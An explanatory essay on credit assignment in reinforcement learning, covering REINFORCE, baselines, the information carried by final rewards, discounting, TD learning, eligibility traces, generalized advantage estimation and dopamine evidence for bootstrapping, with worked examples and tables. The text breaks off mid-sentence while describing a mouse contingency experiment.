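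In the formula, R multiplies every term. After a forty-move win with a reward of 1, each move gets a weight of 1, not 1/40. Minsky had asked whether a million decisions could each receive a millionth of the credit, but REINFORCE gives each decision the full credit. Williams describes the rule as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", which is accurate as long as "spreading" doesn't mean dividing. Dividing the reward equally among the actions wouldn't help, because if every episode has the same length, it is the same as lowering the learning rate.

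An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so a common refinement multiplies each action's term only by the rewards that follow the action. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists this among several versions of the update. With a single final reward, the refinement changes nothing, because that reward follows every action.

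### Why the average update is still right

When every action gets full credit for the final reward, actions that didn't matter get as much credit as those that did, but the undeserved credit cancels out over many episodes.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options. Let y be 1 if it picks the first and 0 if it picks the second, and let p be the probability that it picks the first. If a single parameter w sets p through the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), then ∇log π is y − p. An episode with a return of 1 therefore raises w by α·(1 − p) if the agent picked the first option and lowers it by α·p if it picked the second.

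Suppose the choice has no effect on the return and p is 0.9. In 90% of the winning episodes w rises by 0.1α, and in the other 10% it falls by 0.9α. The average change is zero because the agent reinforces the rare option nine times as strongly as the common one, but one-ninth as often.

If the choice does matter, let q₁ and q₀ be the action values of the two options. The average update is then

α·p(1 − p)·(q₁ − q₀)

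In the earlier game, where the good move won 80% of the time and the bad one 40%, an agent that picks each move half the time gets an average update of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 times the learning rate.

Without α, this expression is the covariance between the choice and the return, and covariance is also the numerator of the correlation that Dickinson thought rats track. Williams similarly described his own rule as working essentially by measuring the correlation between variations in local behaviour and variations in overall performance. Unlike the rat, the agent chooses at random, with probabilities that depend only on the state. Nothing else can therefore systematically produce a correlation between choice and return in that state, so on average the correlation the agent experiences reflects what the action does.

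Like the practised rat, the agent learns very slowly if it hardly ever varies its choice, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. At p = 0.99, the average update in the game falls from 0.1 to 0.004. Williams noted that a simple two-action version of the rule always moves towards the better action on average, but has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. An unlucky run can make the agent stop trying the better action altogether.

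Williams proved that if all parameters have the same learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient. The gradient estimate is therefore called unbiased, although a single update can be very far from the average.

### Baselines

Much of the scatter comes from the reward that both options share, which is easy to remove. Suppose that the good option always pays 101 and the bad one always pays 100, and that the agent picks each half the time. Leaving out the learning rate again, the update is +50.5 after the good option and −50 after the bad one. The average update, +0.25, correctly favors the good option, but each individual update is about 200 times as large.

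Subtracting 100.5 from the return before applying the rule removes the scatter in the updates without changing their average. The update is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the agent picks the good option and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 if it picks the bad one.

The number subtracted is a baseline, b, and the update becomes

Δθ = α·(R − b)·Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of the available actions always sum to 1. In any state, the average of ∇log π is Σ π·(∇π/π) = ∇Σ π = ∇1 = 0, and multiplying it by b still gives zero. This holds for any b that doesn't depend on the action just taken, though b may depend on the state.

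In the example, any baseline between 100 and 101 makes every update point towards the better option. Williams described this property for two-option choices in general. With b = 0 and returns that are always positive, the agent strengthens whatever it has just done, and w takes a random walk with a slight drift in the right direction. Williams reported that baselines based on recent average reward greatly speed up learning. The baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates usually differs slightly from the average reward and is harder to estimate, and he cites simulations that found only a small benefit from using it. Sometimes adding any baseline makes little difference. In the three-state test system of *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013), adding one at a mid-range discount factor reduced the variance only slightly.

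Schulman and colleagues note that multiplying each ∇log π term by the action's true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantages are unknown, so the agent has to estimate them, for example with a critic or, in language models, by comparing several attempts at the same problem.

### The score task

A constant baseline removes the part of the return that is the same in every episode, but it leaves the part that depends on the agent's other actions, and this part is large in long episodes.

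Suppose an agent makes 100 choices in an episode. Each time, it picks one of two options with equal probability, and the good option adds one point. The agent receives only the total, at the end of the episode.

The total averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Each choice contributes 0.25 to the total's variance of 25, or 1% of it. The covariance between one choice and the total is also 0.25. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations, 0.5 and 5, gives a correlation of 0.1.

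To find out which option is better at one choice, we could compare the average total for episodes that took each option. The true difference is 1 point, but the other 99 choices give the totals a standard deviation of almost 5. After N episodes, split evenly between the two options, the standard error of the difference is about 9.95/√N. The true difference reaches three standard errors after 891 episodes.

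The table gives the same calculation for episodes of other lengths. The baseline is the average total, and the updates leave out the learning rate.

| Choices per episode | Average update per choice | Standard deviation of the update | Correlation with the total | Episodes to reach three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 2 (one with each option) |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 81 |
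| 100 | 0.25 | 2.49 | 0.10 | 891 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 7.90 | 0.03 | 8,991 |

The average update is the same in every row. In the score task, each action keeps its full credit as the episode gets longer, but the noise from everything else the agent did grows. The common description of a long episode as diluting the reward is misleading here because it suggests that the actions split a fixed amount of credit. Without a baseline, the noise is much larger. At 100 choices, the standard deviation of the update would be about 25, and the comparison would take some 91,000 episodes.

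The agent needs 900 episodes to be certain about one choice, but it learns about all 100 choices at once and can improve long before it is certain about any of them. With a learning rate of 0.01, each parameter moves by an average of 0.25 over the first 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. By then, around 84 of the 100 parameters have moved the right way, and the average score has risen from 50 to about 56.

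The agent also made the other 99 choices itself and could have recorded them, so they are not noise in the way a coin toss is. Each episode gives one linear equation relating the agent's choices to the total. The 101 unknowns are the effects of the 100 choices and a constant, so an agent that stored little more than 100 episodes could usually solve for all the effects exactly. REINFORCE needs far more episodes because it uses each one once and then discards it. Solving the equations this way works only when the points add up with no element of chance, which is rarely true of real tasks, but it shows that much of the difficulty lies in the learning rule.

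### How little a final reward can reveal

The return itself also limits what any rule can learn. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual complaint about sparse rewards misses the real obstacle. Add a constant to the reward at every step and the rewards are no longer sparse, but the agent has learned nothing new about which actions to prefer. (The example assumes that the agent cannot change the length of an episode. Otherwise the constant would pay it to keep going.)

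They propose instead to measure how much the agent's actions reveal about its returns:

I(A; Z | S) = E[ D_KL( p(Z|s,a) ‖ p(Z|s) ) ]

Z is the return that follows, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the returns that follow a particular action with the returns that follow whatever the policy would do in that state. An advantage compares only the averages of these distributions, so an action that makes the return riskier without changing its average has zero advantage but does carry information. Arumugam and colleagues call a task information-sparse if this information is tiny for every policy the agent might start with. Rewarding the agent for getting closer to its goal increases the information, because almost every move then changes the return.

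In the score task, the total gives ½·log₂(100/99), or about 0.007, bits of information about each choice. The total carries about 4.4 bits altogether, while identifying the better option at every choice would take 100 bits.

Many tasks give less than a total. If the agent learns only whether it succeeded, the reward carries at most

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the chance of success. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) works this out for groups of eight attempts. A group with four successes carries 1 bit per attempt, one with two carries 0.81 and one with a single success carries 0.54.

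Suppose the score task pays 1 for at least 51 points and 0 otherwise. One choice then changes the result only if the other 99 add up to exactly 50, which happens about 8% of the time. Judging that choice takes roughly 1,400 episodes. If the pass mark is 60, the agent passes fewer than 3% of its episodes, each result carries about 0.19 bits of information, and judging one choice takes about 5,900 episodes. With this pass/fail reward, each choice's effect on the reward actually shrinks, and it is also harder to detect.

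More attempts cannot make up for some of this loss. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on locating objects in photographs, where the natural reward is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one. Some models were trained on the amount of overlap, and others on whether it exceeded 0.5 or 0.75. All did about equally well at the loosest standard, but the pass-or-fail models fell behind at standards stricter than their own threshold, however many attempts they made per image. The two groups used different learning algorithms, which may explain some of the gap. But the basic limit would remain with any algorithm, because a pass-or-fail reward is the same for a barely acceptable box and a perfect one.

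These limits have become a subject of debate for language models, whose episodes can be very long. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In ordinary pretraining, it predicts the next token of existing text and gets feedback on every one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates this feedback at about 3 bits per token for most of training. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 0.0001 bits per token after 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 after a million. According to the essay, these figures are upper limits, and a bit about whether the task succeeded may be worth more than a bit about the wording of an internet comment.

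Some experimental evidence fits the low estimate. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared full training of a language model with training a small add-on while keeping the original weights fixed. On mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, even the smallest add-on learned as well as full training did. In one run the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which at one bit per attempt comes to about 320,000 bits. The add-on had about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information. The result shows that a small change to the model was enough, but it doesn't measure how many bits the model learned, and a small change might have been enough for some other reason.

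*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, argues that the few bits in a final reward can produce large improvements because they concern only success at the task. Pretraining supplies far more information, but most of it is irrelevant to any given task. The post accepts that the total information from rewards remains small, which would explain why reinforcement learning works on models that can already do the task some of the time and could never teach a language from scratch.

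The one-bit final reward measures only success, but the agent has to learn which actions led to success, and for any one action the reward is mostly noise. In the score task, a single choice explains 1% of the variation in a reward that measures performance perfectly. The post's claim that the bit is "all signal" is therefore too strong, though a footnote acknowledges that the signal may have high variance.

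Information can also describe progress within an episode. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) considers tasks with a reward of 1 for success at the end and no chance events apart from the agent's own choices. If the probability of success from the current state is p, the agent still needs −log₂ p bits of information to succeed. An agent with a 1/8 chance of success needs 3 bits, and an action that raises the chance to 1/4 reduces this to 2 bits. With a final reward of this kind, the action's advantage is exactly the change in the probability of success, here 0.125.

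The paper concludes from this that policy gradients credit each token by the bits it produces, but that is only approximately true. If three actions raise the chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4, then to 1/2, and then to 1, each yields one bit, but their advantages are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The same amount of information earns more credit when the agent is already closer to success. The advantages add up to 0.875, the final reward minus the original chance of success, so true advantages divide the outcome among the actions. REINFORCE estimates each advantage correctly on average, but in any one episode it gives all three actions the same number.

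A success-or-failure reward also gives no way to rank one success above another. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that every policy that always succeeds gets the maximum score, whether it repeats a single solution or uses many. A win after 20 steps counts the same as a win after 2,000, unless a discount factor makes the later one worth less.

### The arithmetic of discounting

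With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives k steps after an action counts γ^k times its full amount. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead the agent's returns reach. A reward at that distance keeps about 37% of its weight, and the weight falls off quickly beyond it.

| γ | Effective horizon in steps | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
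|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 | 1 |

Small changes to a discount factor near 1 have large effects, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the weight of a reward 1,000 steps away by more than 8,000. According to *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021), the most common setting for many simulated robot tasks is 0.99. Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, let such tasks run for up to 1,000 steps.

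### Discounting as a goal and as a tool

The discount factor can be part of the designer's goal. If later rewards are worth less, the discounted return is the right objective, and an agent that prefers a small reward now to a large one much later is behaving as intended.

Discounting can also reduce noise when the designer cares about the undiscounted total, which is how Schulman and colleagues use it. An action's effect on rewards usually fades, while the noise from later events keeps accumulating, so ignoring the distant future can help. Suppose that the score task gave the agent each point as it was earned. With γ = 1, judging the first choice would still take 891 episodes, because its return would include the points from all 99 later choices. With γ = 0.9, it would take about 38. The discount removes most of the noise without reducing the first choice's measured effect, because the reward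 for that choice arrives immediately.

With one final reward, this benefit disappears. If the first choice's only reward comes 99 steps later, γ = 0.9 multiplies both the effect of the choice and the noise around it by about 1/34,000. The agent still needs 891 episodes, and its updates are smaller by that factor. When many steps share parameters, discounting can make the combined update less noisy, but only by largely ignoring the early steps.

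Schulman and colleagues give a more general way to see the cost. They define a response function, χ(l; s, a), as the amount by which taking action a in state s changes the expected reward l steps later. The discounted advantage is then

A^γ(s, a) = Σ_l γ^l·χ(l; s, a)

A discount γ below 1 effectively drops the terms for rewards that arrive far more than 1/(1 − γ) steps after an action. This does little harm if χ, the action's effect on the expected reward at each later step, has faded to zero by then. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, χ is zero at every step except the last, so for an early action in a long episode, the dropped term contains the action's whole effect.

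Suppose an agent can either pick up a key that will lead to a reward of 1 after 1,000 steps, or take a coin worth 0.01 now and lose the chance of the key. Without discounting, the key is worth 100 times as much as the coin. At γ = 0.99, the key is worth only 0.00004, so the agent learns to take the coin. Running more episodes will only strengthen this preference, because the discount has changed which behaviour scores best. A designer who thinks of γ as a harmless way to stabilise training may miss this and blame noise or poor exploration. Schulman and colleagues warn that bias is worse than variance because it may lead to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

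Common practice mixes the two roles. An update for step t that is meant to maximise the discounted return from the start of the episode multiplies a final reward at step T by γ^(T−t), for the delay between the action and the reward, and by γ^t, because the action comes t steps into the episode. The product is γ^T, which is the same for every action. Most programs leave out γ^t. The table shows the weight each version gives to a final reward of 1 after 1,000 steps, with γ = 0.99 in the last two rows.

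| Version of the update | First action | Action halfway through | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted return, both factors | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Discounted return, γ^t left out | 0.00004 | 0.007 | 1 |

Discounting the objective makes long episodes worth less as a whole, but it doesn't by itself favour recent actions over early ones in the same episode. The strong preference for late actions, which closely resembles the effect of delay on rats, comes from leaving out a factor.

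Thomas (2012), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, showed that two popular algorithms followed biased estimates of the discounted gradient. Later work found that the usual update isn't the gradient of any objective, so the standard guarantees of following a gradient don't automatically apply. People leave the factor out because, as *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* explains, actions late in the episode would otherwise hardly count, making the agent very short-sighted compared with the undiscounted goal people usually care about.

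Discounting can still help in practice when the goal is a high undiscounted return. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trained simulated robots with a widely used policy-gradient algorithm and judged them by their undiscounted returns. Of the five discount factors they tried for the critic, from 0.95 to 1, the best was always below 1. Lower variance was only part of the reason, because a discount below 1 still helped when they made the critic's training targets less noisy. They then gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next, which should help or at least do no harm. With γ = 0.99 the extra samples mostly did no harm, but with γ = 1 performance dropped significantly in four of six tasks. They suggest that long-horizon values are harder for a neural network to learn in a way that generalizes to new states.

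These robots received rewards throughout the episode, so the experiments don't show that a discount would help with one final reward. Zhang and colleagues also designed tasks in which the reward changed sign after a certain step, making later experience a poor guide to earlier decisions. On these tasks, the agent did worse when they left out the factor γ^t.

If the goal is undiscounted, the designer can match the discount's horizon to the length of the task. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* mentions setting γ to at least 1 − 1/T, where T is the episode length. For a 1,000-step episode the minimum is 0.999, which leaves the first action about 37% of the final reward. The designer can also raise γ during training. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient. It proves that if γ rises towards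 1 slowly enough while the learning rate falls, the method regains the standard guarantees of following the undiscounted gradient. But as γ approaches 1, the noise that discounting had suppressed comes back, and the agent needs another way to reduce it.

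## Bootstrapping and eligibility traces

Discounting reduces noise by making distant rewards count for less, which is a poor trade-off when the only reward comes at the end. Another way to reduce noise is to use a critic, the learned estimate of the value function. At every step, the critic predicts how the episode is likely to end, so the agent can judge an action by how much the prediction changes right afterwards. Schulman and colleagues note that psychologists faced the same gap between an action and a late reward, which is called the distal reward problem in psychology, after Clark Hull's 1943 work.

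### The temporal-difference error

Let V(s) be the critic's estimate for a state and v(s) its true value under the current policy. When the agent moves from s_t to s_(t+1) and receives r_t, the temporal-difference (TD) error is

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

The first two terms are a fresh estimate of the value of s_t, made one step later and with more information. The TD error is the difference between this estimate and the old one. One-step TD learning moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

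V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α·δ_t

Here α is again the learning rate, and the value after the end of the episode is zero. Researchers call this kind of update bootstrapping because the critic uses one estimate to correct another.

Suppose a critic estimates the chance of winning from a chess position at 0.6, with γ = 1. The agent moves, the opponent replies, and the critic estimates the chance from the new position at 0.7. No reward has arrived, so δ is +0.1. With α = 0.5, the estimate for the first position rises to 0.65 before the game ends.

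Bootstrapping also makes use of earlier episodes. Suppose an agent has reached a certain position in 100 games and won 70 of them. In its next game it reaches the same position through an opening it has never tried, and it loses. Judged by the return alone, the new opening is worth 0. A bootstrapping critic moves its estimate for the opening towards 0.7, because it has evidence from 100 games about that position. This is sensible only if the state contains everything that matters for the rest of the game. If the new opening used up most of the agent's time and the state leaves out the clock, 0.7 is too high.

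Pignatelli and colleagues describe values as turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. They also give an idealized version of the update, which averages over all possible actions and next states instead of using the ones that occurred. Applying this update to every state at once shrinks the critic's largest error to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the error to less than a tenth of its initial size. At γ = 1, the bound no longer guarantees that the error shrinks, and learning depends instead on every episode ending.

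### A ten-state chain

A small example shows how slowly one-step TD can carry a final reward backwards. An agent passes through ten states in a fixed order and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the tenth. With γ = 1, the true value of every state is 1. The critic starts with estimates of 0 and uses a step size of α = 0.5.

In the first episode, every TD error before the last step is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. When the agent leaves the tenth state, it receives the reward, so δ is 1 and the estimate for that state rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from the ninth state to the tenth has a TD error of 0.5, so the ninth state's estimate rises to 0.25, while the tenth state's rises to 0.75. The reward's influence moves back by one state per episode. It reaches the first state in the tenth episode, when that state's estimate becomes 0.5^10, or about 0.001.

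From then on, the first state's estimate rises quite quickly. Each update keeps half of a state's old estimate and adds half of the next state's, so after n episodes the first state's estimate equals the probability of getting at least ten heads in n coin tosses. It reaches 0.5 after 19 episodes and passes 0.9 after 26. In a chain of 1,000 states, however, the first state's estimate would stay at zero for 999 episodes and take about 2,000 to reach 0.5.

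### Eligibility traces

An eligibility trace speeds this up by keeping a fading record of the states the agent has recently visited. At each step, every state's trace shrinks by the factor γλ, and the current state's trace then rises by 1:

e_t(s) = γλ·e_(t−1)(s) + 1 if s is the current state
e_t(s) = γλ·e_(t−1)(s) otherwise

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. Each TD error now changes every state in proportion to its trace:

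V(s) ← V(s) + α·δ_t·e_t(s)

This method is TD(λ). If the critic is a neural network, the trace has an entry for each parameter instead of each state, and the gradient of V replaces the 1. Models of animal learning use the same rule. *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking* uses a version in which an error changes only the weights of the current input when λ = 0, but can change the weights of all earlier inputs in the trial when λ = 1.

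When the reward arrives in the first episode of the chain, the tenth state has a trace of 1. With λ = 0.9, the ninth state has a trace of 0.9 and the first state has a trace of 0.9^9, or about 0.39. The TD error is 1, so the first state's estimate rises by 0.5 × 0.39, or about 0.19. With λ = 1, every trace is still 1, and the first state's estimate rises by 0.5, as much as the tenth's.

| Episodes completed | First state's estimate, λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
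|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.387 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Researchers call this account the backward view, because each error changes the estimates for states the agent has already left. The forward view describes the same learning by the target towards which each estimate moves. One possible target uses k actual rewards and then the critic's estimate:

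G_t^(k) = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + … + γ^(k−1)·r_(t+k−1) + γ^k·V(s_(t+k))

TD(λ) averages these targets, giving the first a weight of 1 − λ, the second (1 − λ)λ, the third (1 − λ)λ², and so on. The remaining weight goes to the full return at the end of the episode. With λ = 0.9, the target for the first state of the chain gives a weight of 0.1 to the second state's estimate, 0.09 to the third's, and so on, with 0.39 left for the reward itself. In the first episode all the estimates are 0, so the target is 0.39, and half of that is again 0.19.

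The two views give exactly the same total change if the critic's estimates stay fixed until the episode ends. The forward view is easier to reason about, but the backward view is easier to run because the program can update at every step using only what has happened so far.

### Two identities

TD errors have two properties that determine what a critic can do for the link between an action and a final reward. The first holds for any critic, however bad. If we add up all the TD errors in an episode with γ = 1, we get

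Σ δ_t = Σ r_t + [V(s_1) − V(s_0)] + [V(s_2) − V(s_1)] + … + [0 − V(s_T)]

Every estimate except V(s_0) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

Σ δ_t = R − V(s_0)

With a single final reward R, the errors therefore add up to R minus the starting estimate. For example, in the second episode of the chain with λ = 0, the errors are 0.5 and 0.5, and the starting estimate is 0. The critic affects only how this fixed total is distributed over the steps. If it overrates one state by 0.3, the action that leads into that state gets 0.3 too much credit, and the next action gets 0.3 too little.

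The second property requires an exact critic, with V equal to v. If we average the TD error over everything that might happen after action a_t, we get

E[δ_t | s_t, a_t] = E[r_t + γ·v(s_(t+1)) | s_t, a_t] − v(s_t) = q(s_t, a_t) − v(s_t) = A(s_t, a_t)

The second step holds because the action value is the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. So the expected TD error after an action is its advantage, even if the only reward is a thousand steps away. A single TD error can still differ from the advantage if chance affects the next state, but chance events later in the episode don't affect it.

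In the earlier game, the good move wins 80% of the time and the bad one 40%, so the position is worth 0.6 to an agent that picks each half the time. An exact critic values the position after the good move at 0.8, so the TD error is immediately +0.2, whether or not the agent goes on to win. If the agent instead used the return with a baseline of 0.6, the good move would get +0.4 after a win and −0.6 after a loss. The average would still be 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, but the agent would make the good move less likely whenever it played that move and lost, which happens one time in five.

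The improvement is greater in the score task, where the agent makes 100 choices and learns only its total score. Judging a single choice from those totals took 891 episodes. An exact critic estimates the final total as the points so far plus half the number of choices left. A good choice raises this estimate by 0.5 and a bad one lowers it by 0.5, so trying each option once is enough to tell which is better.

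But the agent isn't told how many points it has so far. To know this, the critic must already have learned which option was good at each choice, which is what the agent was trying to learn. An exact critic stores information from earlier final rewards and makes it available at the right moment, but it adds no new information. How many episodes this saves depends on how easily the critic can learn. If the state includes a running score, the critic needs to learn only that a point now is worth a point at the end. Otherwise, it has to estimate 100 separate effects, though it needs far fewer than 891 episodes if it fits them all together.

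An accurate critic thus removes the delay between an action and its feedback, along with most of the noise from the rest of the episode, but it can't increase the action's effect on the outcome. In the pass-or-fail version of the score task, with a pass mark of 51, the agent starts with a 46% chance of passing. A good first choice raises this to 50% and a bad one lowers it to 42%. An exact critic shows this change immediately, but the TD error is only +0.04 or −0.04 because the first choice rarely decides the result.

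### Generalized advantage estimation

So far, the trace has served to train the critic. Schulman and colleagues applied the same idea to the policy. Their generalized advantage estimator credits each action with the TD error that follows it, plus a fading share of later ones:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …

The agent uses Â_t in place of the return in the policy-gradient update. With λ = 0, Â_t is the next TD error. With λ = 1, the estimates cancel as in the first identity, leaving the discounted return minus V(s_t), so the agent again learns from whole returns, with the critic as a baseline.

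"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" explains why this works through reward shaping, an older technique that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state and s′ is the next state. Like the sum of TD errors, these additions cancel over an episode and leave every advantage unchanged. If Φ is the critic's estimate, the shaped reward is the TD error itself. With an exact critic, an action then changes the expected shaped reward only at the next step, because all of its delayed effect on the final reward has moved there. An approximate critic moves part of that effect, and the factor γλ then cuts off the noise from later steps.

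γ and λ appear only as a product in the formula, but they have different effects. With an exact critic, the expected value of each later TD error is the average advantage of a later action, which is zero under the agent's own policy. The later TD errors therefore average zero whatever the agent did at step t, so λ affects the noise in the estimate but not its average. γ changes the values the critic is trained to predict, and can therefore change which behaviour is best.

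Suppose the agent chooses equally often between a key that yields a reward of 1 after 1,000 steps and a coin that yields 0.01 immediately. With γ = 1 and an exact critic, the key has an advantage of about +0.5 for every λ from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, its advantage is about −0.005, and no critic or choice of λ can correct this.

Before the critic has learned anything, though, a low λ can cause the same mistake as a low γ. If every estimate is 0 and λ is 0.99, the final TD error is given a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, when crediting the decision to pick up the key, so the coin looks better. This mistake disappears once the critic learns that holding the key is worth 1. But if the agent stops picking up the key before then, the critic may never get the experience it needs to learn this.

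### Bias and variance

λ = 1 looked best on the chain because nothing in the chain was random. If a coin toss decides whether the final reward is 1 or 0, the true value of every state is 0.5. With α still at 0.5, the first state's estimate never settles. After many episodes, its standard deviation is about 0.29 with λ = 1 but only about 0.13 with λ = 0, because one-step TD passes the reward back slowly, which delays learning but also averages out noise over more past episodes.

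A low λ can bias the policy update, because Â_t then depends heavily on estimates that may be wrong. In the score task, suppose the critic has learned only 80% of each choice's effect, so its estimate moves by 0.4 where it should move by 0.5. The final reward makes up the difference, but only at the end of the episode. The table shows the resulting credit for a good first choice, whose true advantage is 0.5.

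| λ | Average credit for the good first choice | Standard deviation of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.44 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

An intermediate λ is usually a compromise between bias and noise, but here λ = 0.9 is worse than λ = 0 because it adds noise and removes almost none of the bias. A longer trace helps only if something corrects the critic's error within roughly 1/(1 − λ) steps, and in this task nothing does until the final reward. Schulman and colleagues observe that the bias generally shrinks as the estimator uses more actual rewards before relying on the critic, because γ^k reduces the weight on the critic's estimate. With γ = 1 the weight stays the same, so looking further ahead helps only if the critic is more accurate about later states, as it may well be near the end of the episode.

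The bias in the table does little harm because the better option still gets more credit. A critic that valued the bad option above the good one would do much more harm, since with λ = 0 the agent would keep strengthening the wrong choice however many episodes it completed.

In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, the best values of λ were high but usually below 1. On a pole-balancing task, averaged over 21 runs, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 did best. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99, and for a robot learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. They found that λ = 0 led to excessive bias and poor performance. The best λ was also much lower than the best γ, which they attribute to λ introducing far less bias when the critic is reasonably accurate. These robots received rewards throughout the episode, which corrected the critic's errors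 much sooner than a single final reward would.

They trained the critic on complete returns, without bootstrapping, so only the advantage estimates relied on its predictions. When they tried TD(λ) targets for the critic, they noticed no difference in performance. They also updated the policy before the critic. In the reverse order, a critic that fitted the latest episodes perfectly would have made every TD error zero, and the policy would have had nothing to learn from.

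### Dopamine and TD errors

Animals may use something like the TD error too. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond strongly to an unexpected reward. After training, they respond to the cue that predicts the reward and much less to the reward itself, and their activity drops if the reward doesn't come. The TD error is likewise positive when a cue raises the expected reward, close to zero when an expected reward arrives, and negative when it doesn't.

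The chain suggests a more specific test of whether the brain bootstraps. With λ = 0, the TD errors form a bump that starts at the reward and moves backwards over successive episodes, becoming lower and wider. In the eleventh episode, the largest error is 0.25, halfway along the chain. With λ = 1, there is no moving bump; the error at the reward shrinks while the error at the cue grows, provided the cue comes as a surprise. A gradual shift in dopamine activity from the reward back to the cue would therefore be evidence of bootstrapping, and the absence of such a shift would be evidence against it.

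For a long time nobody had seen such a shift. *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022) reported one in mice, in both dopamine cell activity and dopamine release in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. An earlier version, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2020), describes the method. Untrained mice learned that an odour predicted water, with a longer delay between the two than in the group's previous study. As they learned, the peak dopamine response moved earlier by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average, and a shift appeared in every animal. Licking did not explain the shift, because the licks came after the dopamine peak and their timing did not shift consistently.

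Amo and colleagues also simulated the experiment. TD(λ) produced a small travelling bump, while learning from complete returns produced none. A slow sensor, which adds up activity over time, made the small bump easier to see. This may be one reason earlier recordings of individual spikes missed it. The result favours bootstrapping over learning only from complete returns, but the experiment involved delays of seconds and a cue that the mouse did nothing to produce.

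Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*. They used light to activate a type of neuron in the striatum whose activity resembles a value estimate, and recorded how dopamine responded. Dopamine rose briefly when the stimulation started and fell when it stopped. During steady stimulation, it stayed slightly below baseline. A TD error behaves the same way if γ is below 1, because when the value stays at V and no reward comes, δ = γV − V, which is negative. The mice showed this pattern without having learned any task, so the circuit itself seems to compute something close to a difference between successive values.

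The same recordings gave an estimated γ of 0.53 per second. Campbell and colleagues cite two earlier estimates, 0.56 and about 0.9. A reward ten seconds away keeps about 0.2% of its weight at 0.53 and 35% at 0.9. With any of these estimates, this signal would reach only a short way back from a late reward unless other cues along the way carried value.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) rejected TD errors and proposed instead that animals learn by looking back from a reward for what might have caused it. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* explains that their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), compares the strength of a cue's memory trace at the moment of reward with its average strength. If a cue tends to come before rewards, its trace is stronger at those moments than at others.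 TD learning estimates how likely a reward is after a cue, while ANCCR first estimates how likely the cue was before a reward. Both can use eligibility traces, so the presence of traces alone does not distinguish them.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the two accounts by changing contingency. Thirty mice first learned that water followed one odour 75% of the time and never came without it. For some mice, the experimenters then added free water on trials that had been blank, which raised the chance of water without the odour from 0 to 50%. A second group received the same extra water, but a new odour preceded it. The usual measure of contingency is the chance of reward with the cue minus the chance without it. By this measure, the original odour's contingency fell from 0.75 to 0.25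 in both groups.

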